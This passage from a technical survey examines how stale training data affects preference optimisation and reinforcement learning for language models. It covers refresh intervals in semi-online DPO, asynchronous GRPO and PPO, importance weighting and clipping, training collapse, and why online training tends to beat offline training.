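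The data seems to be the cause. Early in training, the model's responses were mostly either very short or very long, and the short ones were more often correct. Preferring correct responses therefore also meant preferring short ones, and a model can learn to be brief much more easily than it can learn mathematics. In the runs that stayed stable, responses gradually became longer.

In chat the drift went the other way, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues saved several versions of each model and kept the one with the highest length-adjusted reward, but they did not correct the drift during training. All their chat runs used a fixed reference, so a fixed reference does not always lead to collapse.

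They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. In maths, entropy fell sharply in both the online and semi-online runs, although average response length stayed stable. The fall matters for any method that compares several samples, because if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, fewer problems will have both a correct and an incorrect response. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but they measured its entropy on training responses written by an earlier model, so they could not have detected one. Entropy fell less in chat. Adding a reward for entropy to the maths objective did not reliably keep entropy stable at any of the strengths they tried.

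### What carried over between maths and chat

A sensible refresh interval does not prevent a model from losing skills that the reward does not measure. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this only with online DPO. Training on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0, a loss more than twice as large as the maths gain from training online instead of offline. Training on maths alone slightly raised the AlpacaEval win rate, from 32.0 to 36.2.

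The order of training also mattered. A model trained on chat and then on maths scored 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while one trained in the reverse order scored 33.3 and 78.8. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the better single-task model on each benchmark.

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that maths training helps in chat because the chat benchmarks include some maths and coding questions. The number of prompts may also explain part of the improvement. The chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000 and the run that went from maths to chat used 100,000.

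### One extra collection of preferences

A year earlier, Xu and colleagues had approached the same question by asking how many collection phases a developer should use if it can pay for only a fixed number of preference labels. They trained Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 10,000 prompts per task. With one phase, the fine-tuned model generates all the pairs in advance, as in offline DPO. With two phases, it generates half the pairs in advance, and the partly trained model generates the rest midway through training.

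Their method, BPO, also replaces the reference policy with the sampling policy at each data collection, so the penalty always keeps the model close to the version that produced its current data. An open reward model, RM-deberta, was used in place of human labellers, and also to calculate the final win rates by comparing the trained model's responses with reference texts.

| Training | Collection phases | Reference policy | Summaries | Helpfulness |
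|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 38.8% | 66.2% |
| Offline DPO | 1 | Fixed | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | Reset once | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| On-policy DPO | One per update | Fixed | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | One per update | Reset at every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

One extra phase raised the win rate by 8.2 points on summaries of Reddit posts and by 6.9 points on helpful answers. These are 47% and 61% of the gains from collecting new pairs at every update. On summaries, getting the rest of the gain took about 600 phases instead of two. Regenerating the data more often therefore still helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

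The helpfulness result is less reliable than it looks because one poor run lowered the offline average. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the offline runs scored 84.8%, 85.8% and 76.0%. Without the last of these, the extra phase would have added about 4 points. RM-deberta's double role is a more general weakness, as it was in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. More frequent collection gives the model more chances to learn the judge's biases, so the absolute win rates probably overstate the performance of the methods that collect most often.

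BPO also changes both the data and the reference, and the table allows their effects to be roughly separated. On-policy DPO renews the data at every update but keeps the reference fixed. On summaries, this added 5.2 points to offline DPO, and moving the reference as well added another 12.3, so most of BPO's advantage over offline DPO came from the reference. On helpfulness, the new data contributed more, adding 8.4 points compared with 2.9 from the moving reference.

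Part of the reason may be that resetting the reference weakens the overall penalty, as the calculation in the previous section showed. Xu and colleagues tested another explanation, that a later reference is a better model. They gave on-policy DPO a fixed reference already trained with BPO until it stopped improving. On-policy DPO still did worse than BPO with a moving reference, so the quality of the reference cannot explain the whole advantage.

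Moving the reference made training less stable. Xu and colleagues trained small add-on weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model. When they used one set of these weights and reset the reference at every update, performance deteriorated early in training. They had to train five sets together and average them. Using a slowly moving average of the model as the reference did not solve the problem.

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on on-policy data, resetting the reference every $K$ updates and varying only $K$. The best accuracy was 50% with a fixed reference, 68% with $K = 2000$, 71% with $K = 1000$ and $K = 500$, and 73% with $K = 200$. A related loss that uses no reference reached 75%. They argue that resets help because DPO's learning signal fades as the model moves away from the reference, and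 each reset restores it. They describe the experiment only briefly, and the small differences may be noise, but the pattern resembles that of the BPO experiment, where rare resets also brought most of the improvement.

### How far the model moves

The number of updates was a poor guide in the BPO experiments too. The data were renewed once, after about 300 updates on summaries and about 75 on helpfulness. The helpfulness batches were four times as large, so the model had trained on nearly the same number of pairs in both cases.

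Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used the longest intervals in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. They trained five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths. GRPO usually makes about four updates per batch of responses, so it would regenerate the data about 1,024 times in 4,096 updates. Tian and colleagues regenerated it only four times, once every 1,024 updates. Their modified method equalled or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models.

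Ordinary GRPO failed at this interval. Like PPO, it normally clips each token's importance weight, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, at 0.8 and 1.2. As the model moved away from the sampling policy, clipping removed more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to between 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

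They traced the collapse to responses that scored below their group's average. Training makes such responses less likely, and over hundreds of updates it can push an early token to less than a ten-thousandth of its original probability. The current model would then almost never reach the rest of that response. GRPO still trains on the later tokens because it weights each token by its own ratio, and those ratios may remain close to 1.

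Removing only the extremely unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. By default, Tian and colleagues drop a whole response from the update if it contains an extremely unlikely token, so an old response stays in use as long as the current model could plausibly have written it.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also found that the tolerable interval depends on the method. For online DPO in chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, sampling once every 32 updates gave the best results, and sampling at every update was both slower and worse. In maths, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, sampling every 64 updates was significantly worse than sampling at every update, although the total amount of data was the same.

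They closed this gap without sampling more often. They compared the current model with a copy that they refreshed every 12 to 24 updates, rather than with the model that had generated the responses, and they limited the ratios before using them in the loss. Accuracy on Math500 was then 59.3%, the same as with sampling at every update. Refreshing the copy at every update made the reward collapse. In chat, a similar change raised the AlpacaEval score of DPO on fixed pairs from 18.1% to 24.8%, matching online DPO (25.0%). But results were significantly worse when they trained on the quarter of the responses that were least likely under the starting model.

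Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory and experiments in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. They find that clipping helps GRPO mainly by restraining the update, and that the correction for outdated data matters much less.

Old data caused more trouble in the PPO-type experiments of *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), where 23 of 29 runs failed when they made more than one update per batch, against 8 of 45 with a single update. Batch size also mattered, so these results don't establish that even an interval of two is dangerous. All 25 single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch were stable, while the worst group of multi-update runs divided 256 responses among eight updates, leaving 32 for each. Updates based on so few responses are noisy, and noise also moves the model away from its data. The paper attributes the stable runs to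 small steps, each averaged over many responses.

The evidence on larger models is less direct. Lanchantin and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues report that the improvements from their modified loss persist at 27 billion parameters, but this result does not concern the refresh interval. Sun and colleagues compared only two refresh schedules in their 70-billion-parameter experiments.

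### What longer intervals save

Human labelling takes time, so developers who rely on it have a clear reason to leave long intervals between collections. If each collection took a week, 600 would take more than eleven years. Few developers could ask people for new labels at every update, so the useful comparison for them is between collecting data once and collecting it two or three times.

With an automatic judge, the saving comes from generating responses and training in parallel. At $s = 1$, the machines that generate responses must wait for the latest parameters, and the machines that train must wait for the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the benefit of generating in parallel grows with $s$ and depends on the implementation, but they do not measure it.

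Tian and colleagues reduced generation time by a factor of 1.82 and total training time by a factor of 1.53, on average over their five models. Part of the speedup comes from freeing memory. Systems that switch often between generating and training usually keep the training data structures loaded throughout, which leaves less memory for generating many responses at once. Working in four long stages lets generation and training each use all the memory. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in chat, where online GRPO took over twelve times as long as offline GRPO. Their modified offline version took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, so it was roughly six times faster than online training for the same performance.

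Some developers have chosen semi-online training for these reasons. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites queries for a large video search service. Its developers retrain it every week. They build each phase's preference pairs once and train on them for a full pass. They rejected GRPO mainly because it computes gradients for every sampled response, whereas their method needs them only for the best and worst few. They say their experience is consistent with the finding that semi-online training closes most of the gap to on-policy training.

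*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) applies semi-online DPO to a model that designs protein sequences. Several programs predict each candidate's properties, and they are easier to run on large batches between training stages than during training. The paper justifies this choice by citing Lanchantin and colleagues for the claim that semi-online training is as effective as online training. Their experiments used a single language model, which is weak evidence for that claim, especially for a task as different as protein design.

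## How stale is the data in training that is called online?

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning at scale usually run generation and training in parallel, so the model has often changed several times before a response reaches the trainer. A semi-online DPO run that renews its data every ten updates may therefore use fresher responses than a run its developers call online.

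### Why developers accept old responses

In a synchronous loop, generation and training alternate. Response lengths vary widely, so much of the hardware sits idle until the longest responses finish. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per update when six GPUs alternated between generating and training, and 26 seconds when four generated while the other two trained.

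Using separate machines for generation and training also lets each task run on suitable software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model generated responses twelve times as fast with a dedicated generation program as with a standard training library. In their simplest asynchronous scheme, the trainer updates the model on responses from its previous version while the current version generates the next batch, so every response is one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way with online DPO reached the same win rate against human-written answers as a synchronous run (57.2%) in 38% less time. On school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training.

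A delay of one update did no visible harm in these runs. Even without a delay, the data may be slightly off-policy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) that generation and training programs can compute different probabilities for the same text from the same parameters.

### Generation staleness and waiting staleness

Delays grow when responses are long and the generating machines run freely. In the kind of system that Li and colleagues study, a response goes through these steps:

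1. The trainer sends its latest parameters to the generating machines at intervals.
2. A generating machine takes a prompt and writes a response. For each token, it records the token's probability and the version of the model that wrote it.
3. If new parameters arrive midway, the machine loads them and continues the same response. A long response can thus contain text from several versions.
4. A verifier or reward model scores the finished response, which then waits in a pool.
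5. The trainer draws responses from the pool until it has a full batch, and updates the parameters.

Li and colleagues define a response's staleness as the number of updates since the model wrote it, averaged over its tokens. Generation staleness builds up while the model is still writing, and waiting staleness builds up afterwards:

$$\text{staleness} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

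Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $v_t$ is the version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the response is finished, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it uses the response. Suppose version 100 generates the first half of a response and version 102 generates the second half. The trainer is at version 103 when the response is finished and at version 107 when it uses the response. Generation staleness is then 2, the average of 3 and 1, and waiting staleness is 4.

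GRPO adds to the waiting because it compares a group of responses to the same prompt. The trainer cannot use any of them until the slowest one is finished (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Waiting staleness also grows when the machines generate responses faster than the trainer uses them. If the pool holds enough responses for eight updates, a new response waits about eight updates on average. This backlog brings no benefit because the trainer is already working at full speed, so Li and colleagues discard responses whenever the pool exceeds a target size. Discarding by age alone would remove many answers to hard problems, because long responses age most while the model is writing them. Their method, PACE, counts waiting staleness in full but discounts generation staleness if an updated model still gives the earlier part of the response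 similar probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on six sets of competition maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.1% with synchronous training, 36.3% with unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.3% with PACE. Discarding data by raw age gave 39.2%. Unfiltered asynchronous training fell further behind with a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code while reasoning, which scored 45.1% with synchronous training, 29.2% with unfiltered asynchronous training and 47.9% with PACE. PACE took 28 seconds per update, so it kept nearly all of the speed advantage of asynchronous training. For every method, Li and colleagues report the saved version of the model with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

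### Reweighting old responses

Instead of discarding old responses, a developer can correct for their age. Suppose the old model gave a certain answer 10% of the time and the current model gives it 30% of the time. Among 100 old responses, the answer appears about ten times. If each of these counts three times, the answer has the same influence as in 100 new responses. The factor of three is the answer's importance weight, or importance ratio. The correction works for any quantity $f(y)$ that training averages over responses:

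$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)],$$

where $\mu$ is the sampling policy and $\pi$ the current one. It requires only that the sampling policy could have produced every response that the current policy might produce.

A response's ratio is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so small changes compound. If the current model makes every token 1.001 times as probable, a response of 5,000 tokens has a ratio of $1.001^{5000} \approx 148$. If it makes every token 0.999 times as probable, the ratio is about 0.007. The two responses differ in weight by a factor of about 22,000, although each token's probability changed by only 0.1%.

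The weighted average is still correct over infinitely many responses, but a batch contains perhaps a few hundred. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$. If one response in a batch of 256 has a weight of 148 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 7. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates. They lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, when the effective sample size falls. They also subtract a baseline to reduce the noise. With both changes, training stayed stable on responses 128 updates old.

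PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token with its own ratio. This keeps the weights close to 1 but does not account for whether the current model would have reached that point in the text. Tian and colleagues traced this problem in their collapsed runs.

The advantages can also be out of date. Suppose the old model often started a proof with a sound step but then made a mistake. Most responses with that step earned no reward, so the step has a negative advantage. If the current model can complete the proof, training on these responses discourages a good step, however accurate the ratio is. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this advantage staleness in *COPC*. When their variant of PPO estimates a token's advantage, it also reweights what came after that token. On a search task, the variant stayed stable while most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training,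 and its gains persisted with responses 64 updates old. It was 1.7 times as fast per update as synchronous PPO.

### Clipping, truncation and masking

Most methods limit the ratios. In PPO's clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1 contributes $\min(1.5,\, 1.2) = 1.2$. Small parameter changes don't alter this value, so the token has no effect on the update. With an advantage of −1, the token contributes $\min(-1.5,\, -1.2) = -1.5$, which isn't clipped, so training still lowers the token's probability back toward its value under the old policy.

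Truncation caps the weight. With a cap of 2, a ratio of 148 counts as 2, and the text still contributes to the update. Masking gives zero weight to tokens whose ratios fall outside a chosen range. Both methods make the weighted average slightly wrong but much less noisy.

None of these methods strictly limits how far the model moves. Ritter and colleagues note that every ratio is 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so clipping has no effect. That one update, if large, can move the model far from the sampling policy. Clipping then removes the gradient for the affected tokens but does not pull the model back.

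With old data, clipping can also keep the model close to an outdated policy if the ratio compares the current model with a version from many updates ago. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the asynchronous training system AReaL avoids this by using two ratios. One compares a recent version with the sampling policy and corrects for the age of the data. The other compares the current model with that recent version, and AReaL clips only this one.

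### Longer delays and collapse

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO with no correction beyond its usual clipping. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems and varied only the delay between generating responses and training on them. Training was stable with no delay. With a delay of 8 updates, reward and accuracy collapsed around update 220, and with delays of 16 and 32, they collapsed around updates 150 and 130. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

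In synchronous training, the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients stayed near 0. At a delay of 16, it began to rise around update 80, well before the reward collapsed. A plausible reason is that old responses do not reflect corrections the model has already made, so the next gradient repeats those corrections and the model overshoots.

GAC monitors this similarity. If its absolute value is below 0.05, GAC applies the update as usual. Between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous gradient. At a similarity of 0.2, for example, a quarter of that part remains. At 0.3 or above, GAC skips the update.

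For the main comparison, Xu, Su and colleagues trained four models at a delay of 16. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven maths benchmarks. BAPO adjusts the clipping range during training, and M2PO masks the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO, delay 16 | BAPO, delay 16 | M2PO, delay 16 | GAC, delay 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
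| Qwen3, 1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

On the largest model, GAC came within 0.1 points of synchronous training, while BAPO and M2PO fell 4 to 5 points short. GAC remained stable at a delay of 32, where uncorrected GRPO collapsed. Differences of a few tenths mean little, since the synchronous 8-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion-parameter one. All the tasks were maths problems with a verifier, so the results may not hold for chat.

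All these runs used the same learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied it together with the refresh interval. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, again with uncorrected GRPO. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models:

| Refresh interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
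|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. All runs in the table were stable when this product was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. This fits the earlier evidence that the distance the model has moved matters more than the number of updates. A lower learning rate also tends to slow learning, which probably offsets part of the time saved by the longer interval.

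In every unstable run, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was $3.2\times10^{-5}$, so the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. A slightly lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. At an interval of 32, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but was still stable after about 1,400 updates with $8\times10^{-8}$. A test of 200 updates would not have distinguished the two settings.

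The collapse times look more regular than they are. Song and colleagues date each collapse to the first renewed sampling policy that shows it, so at an interval of 32 every date is a multiple of 32. Collapse times also differ between models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tested only at an interval of 16, lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each unstable learning rate. In the GAC experiments, which used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lasted at least 130 updates, and it collapsed sooner with longer delays. A developer can use the product to guide the tuning of one model, but would have to measure the threshold again for another.

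### Asynchronous delays and refresh intervals

In iterative and semi-online training, the age of the data rises from 0 to $s-1$ updates and then returns to 0, so the average is $(s-1)/2$. Asynchronous systems do not regularly reset the age of all the data at once, but many limit the delay. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the generating machines received new parameters every one to four updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares several maximum delays in one asynchronous design and reports that 8 worked best.

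| Training | Age of responses, in updates |
|---|---|
| One-step asynchronous training | 1 |
| Asynchronous training at the best limit in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | Up to 8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 0 to 9, average 4.5 |
| Main GAC comparison | 16 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 0 to 99, average 49.5 |
| A full first round of iterative RPO | 0 to about 470 |

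The data ages in online and semi-online training clearly overlap, so a method's name is a poor guide to how fresh its data is. The ages are only roughly comparable, however, because learning rates and batch sizes differ. Delays in asynchronous training may also grow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that exchanging parameters less often would make it easier to spread training over several data centres.

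### Why DPO may tolerate older data

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO estimate how a small change in the parameters would affect the current model's average reward. Responses from another model give the wrong average unless importance ratios correct it. DPO's loss doesn't use this average, but fits the gap between two implicit rewards to a preference label. The label remains valid however old the responses are, though old pairs may not include the mistakes that the current model makes.

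Noukhovitch and colleagues tested several losses on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 410-million-parameter model. They generated enough responses for $N$ updates, made those updates and then generated again. PPO was the best method at $N = 1$ and did about as well at $N = 2$, but became much worse as $N$ grew. Online DPO was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Training lasted 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ they generated responses only four times, and this run closely resembled iterative DPO.

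They suggest that DPO may be robust to older data because it compares a better response with a worse one, since supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses was not robust. Larger policy models also tolerated older data. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO came close to its best result even at $N = 64$. Using a larger reward model did not improve tolerance to older data.

Ritter and colleagues apply similar reasoning to rewards without preference pairs. They start from the same exact solution as DPO but use the sampling policy $\mu$ as the reference, which gives

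$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Their method, OAPL, estimates $V^*$ from a group of responses and minimises the squared difference between the two sides, with the current policy in place of $\pi^*$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and one response in four is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the others. Then $V^*$ is about 0.36, and the loss is lowest when the correct response is 1.9 times as probable as under the sampling policy and the incorrect ones are 0.7 times as probable. These targets do not change as the data ages, so training has a definite stopping point. A policy gradient without clipping or a penalty would keep pushing the probabilities in the same direction.

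In maths, OAPL refreshed its sampling policy every 50 updates and still outperformed GRPO, whose sampling policy lagged by at most one update, on average over three runs. Training also remained stable at an interval of 100 updates. For code, Ritter and colleagues generated responses only twice and trained for about 400 updates on the first set. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO from the same starting point. Its training used about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. But they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves. This coding run was in effect a two-round iterative method, with the reference reset between rounds.

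How much delay training can tolerate depends on corrections for old data as well as on the choice of loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared small models on one task, and their PPO lacked the corrections that later methods added. COPC, a policy-gradient method, worked with responses 64 updates old, and the modified GRPO of Tian and colleagues worked with a refresh interval of 1,024. DPO may need fewer adjustments to tolerate old responses, but a corrected policy-gradient method can tolerate them too.

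## Does a model learn more from its own recent answers?

All the methods described so far sample responses from some version of the model being trained. A developer could instead use a fixed dataset of good answers from other models and save the compute that sampling requires. The usual argument for using the model's own answers is that they contain its own mistakes, such as the invented citations.

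Two properties of recent answers could matter. They are fresh, meaning that a recent version of the model wrote them, and they are close to the model, meaning that the current version gives them a fairly high probability. Fresh answers are normally close, but an answer can be close without being fresh. The model may have written it a thousand updates ago and still be likely to write it today, or it may come from another model that writes in a similar way. Researchers do not always distinguish the two properties. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), on reducing hallucinations in models that process images, calls a response on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than a negligible probability, regardless of who wrote it or when. The difference affects a developer's costs, because selecting or rewriting old text can produce close data without the new sampling that fresh data require.

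### The same loss, online and offline

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain why online training usually beats offline training. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. In place of true human preferences, they used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, both to relabel all the pairs and to determine the final win rates.

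The offline runs trained the policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a smaller preference model on those pairs. At every update, the current policy then wrote two responses per prompt, and the smaller model labelled them. Both kinds of run used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

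Unlike DPO, IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, which is 5 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned starting model, because a policy that has moved further from it has had more opportunity to gain or lose quality. On all four datasets, win rates first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on an imperfect training signal while its true quality declines. Online policies generally won more often at the same divergence, and their best win rates were higher on every dataset. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, which gave offline training an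 advantage in this comparison.

The online runs used no extra human judgements, so their new samples may not have added any information. The next section discusses this objection.

### Old data in a different order

Online training may do better simply because it uses a greater variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run, 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the batches in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because the starting model, the data and the updates are the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. This policy had the same training data as the online policy, but it did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online result only on the Chatbot Arena data.

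This is their most informative experiment because the two runs use the same responses and labels in a different order. The order can explain why the shuffled run did worse, since the variety of the responses and the quality of the judge were the same in both. After shuffling, some early updates use responses that the starting model would hardly ever generate, because they come from a much later policy. Some late updates use responses of a kind that the policy no longer produces.

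Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling. Light shuffling made no visible difference, and performance fell only when they shuffled more heavily. This was early evidence that nearly on-policy data are good enough, and the later experiments on refresh intervals confirmed it.

The order of the data mattered less when Tang and colleagues used a simpler loss that only raised the probability of the better response in each pair and ignored the other. With this loss, training on shuffled data did about as well as online training. A plausible reason is that this loss, unlike IPO and DPO, cannot fall while both responses become less probable. In their IPO runs, the preferred responses in the fixed dataset became less probable under every method, most of all in offline training. Fresh data may therefore help partly because it compensates for a weakness of losses that compare two responses.

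The gap between shuffled and online training also narrowed on two of the three datasets tested as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The larger models trained for fewer updates with smaller batches, so size was not the only difference. Still, this agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues, who found that older data hurt larger policies less.

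### Stronger answers and more accurate rankings

Tang and colleagues tested whether better answers in the fixed dataset would improve offline training. They had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, generate both responses in every pair, and the golden judge labeled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the fine-tuned model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that generated the data, but the derivation assumes that the data could contain any possible response, whereas a well-trained policy generates only a narrow range of responses.

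Two more datasets suggest that offline training worked best when the fine-tuned model it started from could plausibly have written at least one response in each pair. In the first dataset, each pair had one response from the fine-tuned model and one from the online policy after 800 updates. In the second, the responses came from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Both datasets had a clear contrast in quality, but offline training did markedly better on the first. The original pairs were also hard to beat. The fine-tuned model had learned to imitate both responses in those pairs, so they resembled its own answers.

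Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline policies do worse because they are poor at telling good responses from bad ones. A policy ranks two responses by its implicit reward. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to the win rate. A policy can rank the fixed pairs correctly by making the worse response much less probable and the better one slightly less probable, which does not make it more likely to write a good response.

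The experiments all used policies that were small even by 2024 standards and the same golden judge to define quality. These choices affect the shuffling result less than they affect the absolute win rates, because the shuffling experiment compares two runs on identical data.

### How much of the response space the data must cover

A theoretical argument for sampling comes from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare DPO with an online method that trains a reward model on the same fixed pairs and then samples from the policy while optimising it. The comparison rests on coverage, which measures how much more probable a response can become than it was under the reference policy, here also the policy that wrote the data:

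$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C.$$

Global coverage requires this bound to hold for every possible policy $\pi$. For each response, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. For language models, this requires an extremely large $C$. If the reference policy gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and $C$ must be at least $10^{100}$.

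Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The constant for this smaller set is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. It can still be large, because a policy with a small average divergence can greatly change the probability of a rare response. Song, Swamy and colleagues therefore have to assume that the constant is of reasonable size.

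They prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the penalised objective by an amount at most proportional to the global constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. Without global coverage, DPO can have a small $\varepsilon$ and still end at an arbitrarily bad policy. The bound for the online method uses the local constant instead of the global one, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

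A small example, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and gives C one in a million. A and B are equally good and C is terrible, so the dataset contains A and B but almost certainly not C. With $\beta = 1$ and true rewards of 0 for A and B, the best policy is practically the reference policy. Suppose DPO instead learns an implicit reward of −0.1 for both:

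| Response | Reference policy | Learned policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.452 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.452 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.095 | 11.5 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between A and B, which is still zero, so the loss is as low as for the best policy even though almost one answer in ten is now terrible. The squared error on typical reference responses is only 0.01. A fixed dataset without C provides no training signal to correct this.

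An online method would sample C about once in ten or eleven responses. Each time, the penalty for moving away from the reference would be 11.5, far more than the reward a reasonable reward model would assign. Training would therefore make C rare again. Even without a penalty, a judge who saw C would rank it below A and B.

### Samples without new labels

Sampling can help in this example even if nobody judges the new responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues use this fact in their method HyPO, which trains on a fixed preference dataset with DPO but also samples from the current policy to measure and penalise its divergence from the reference model. The samples need no labels or reward model.

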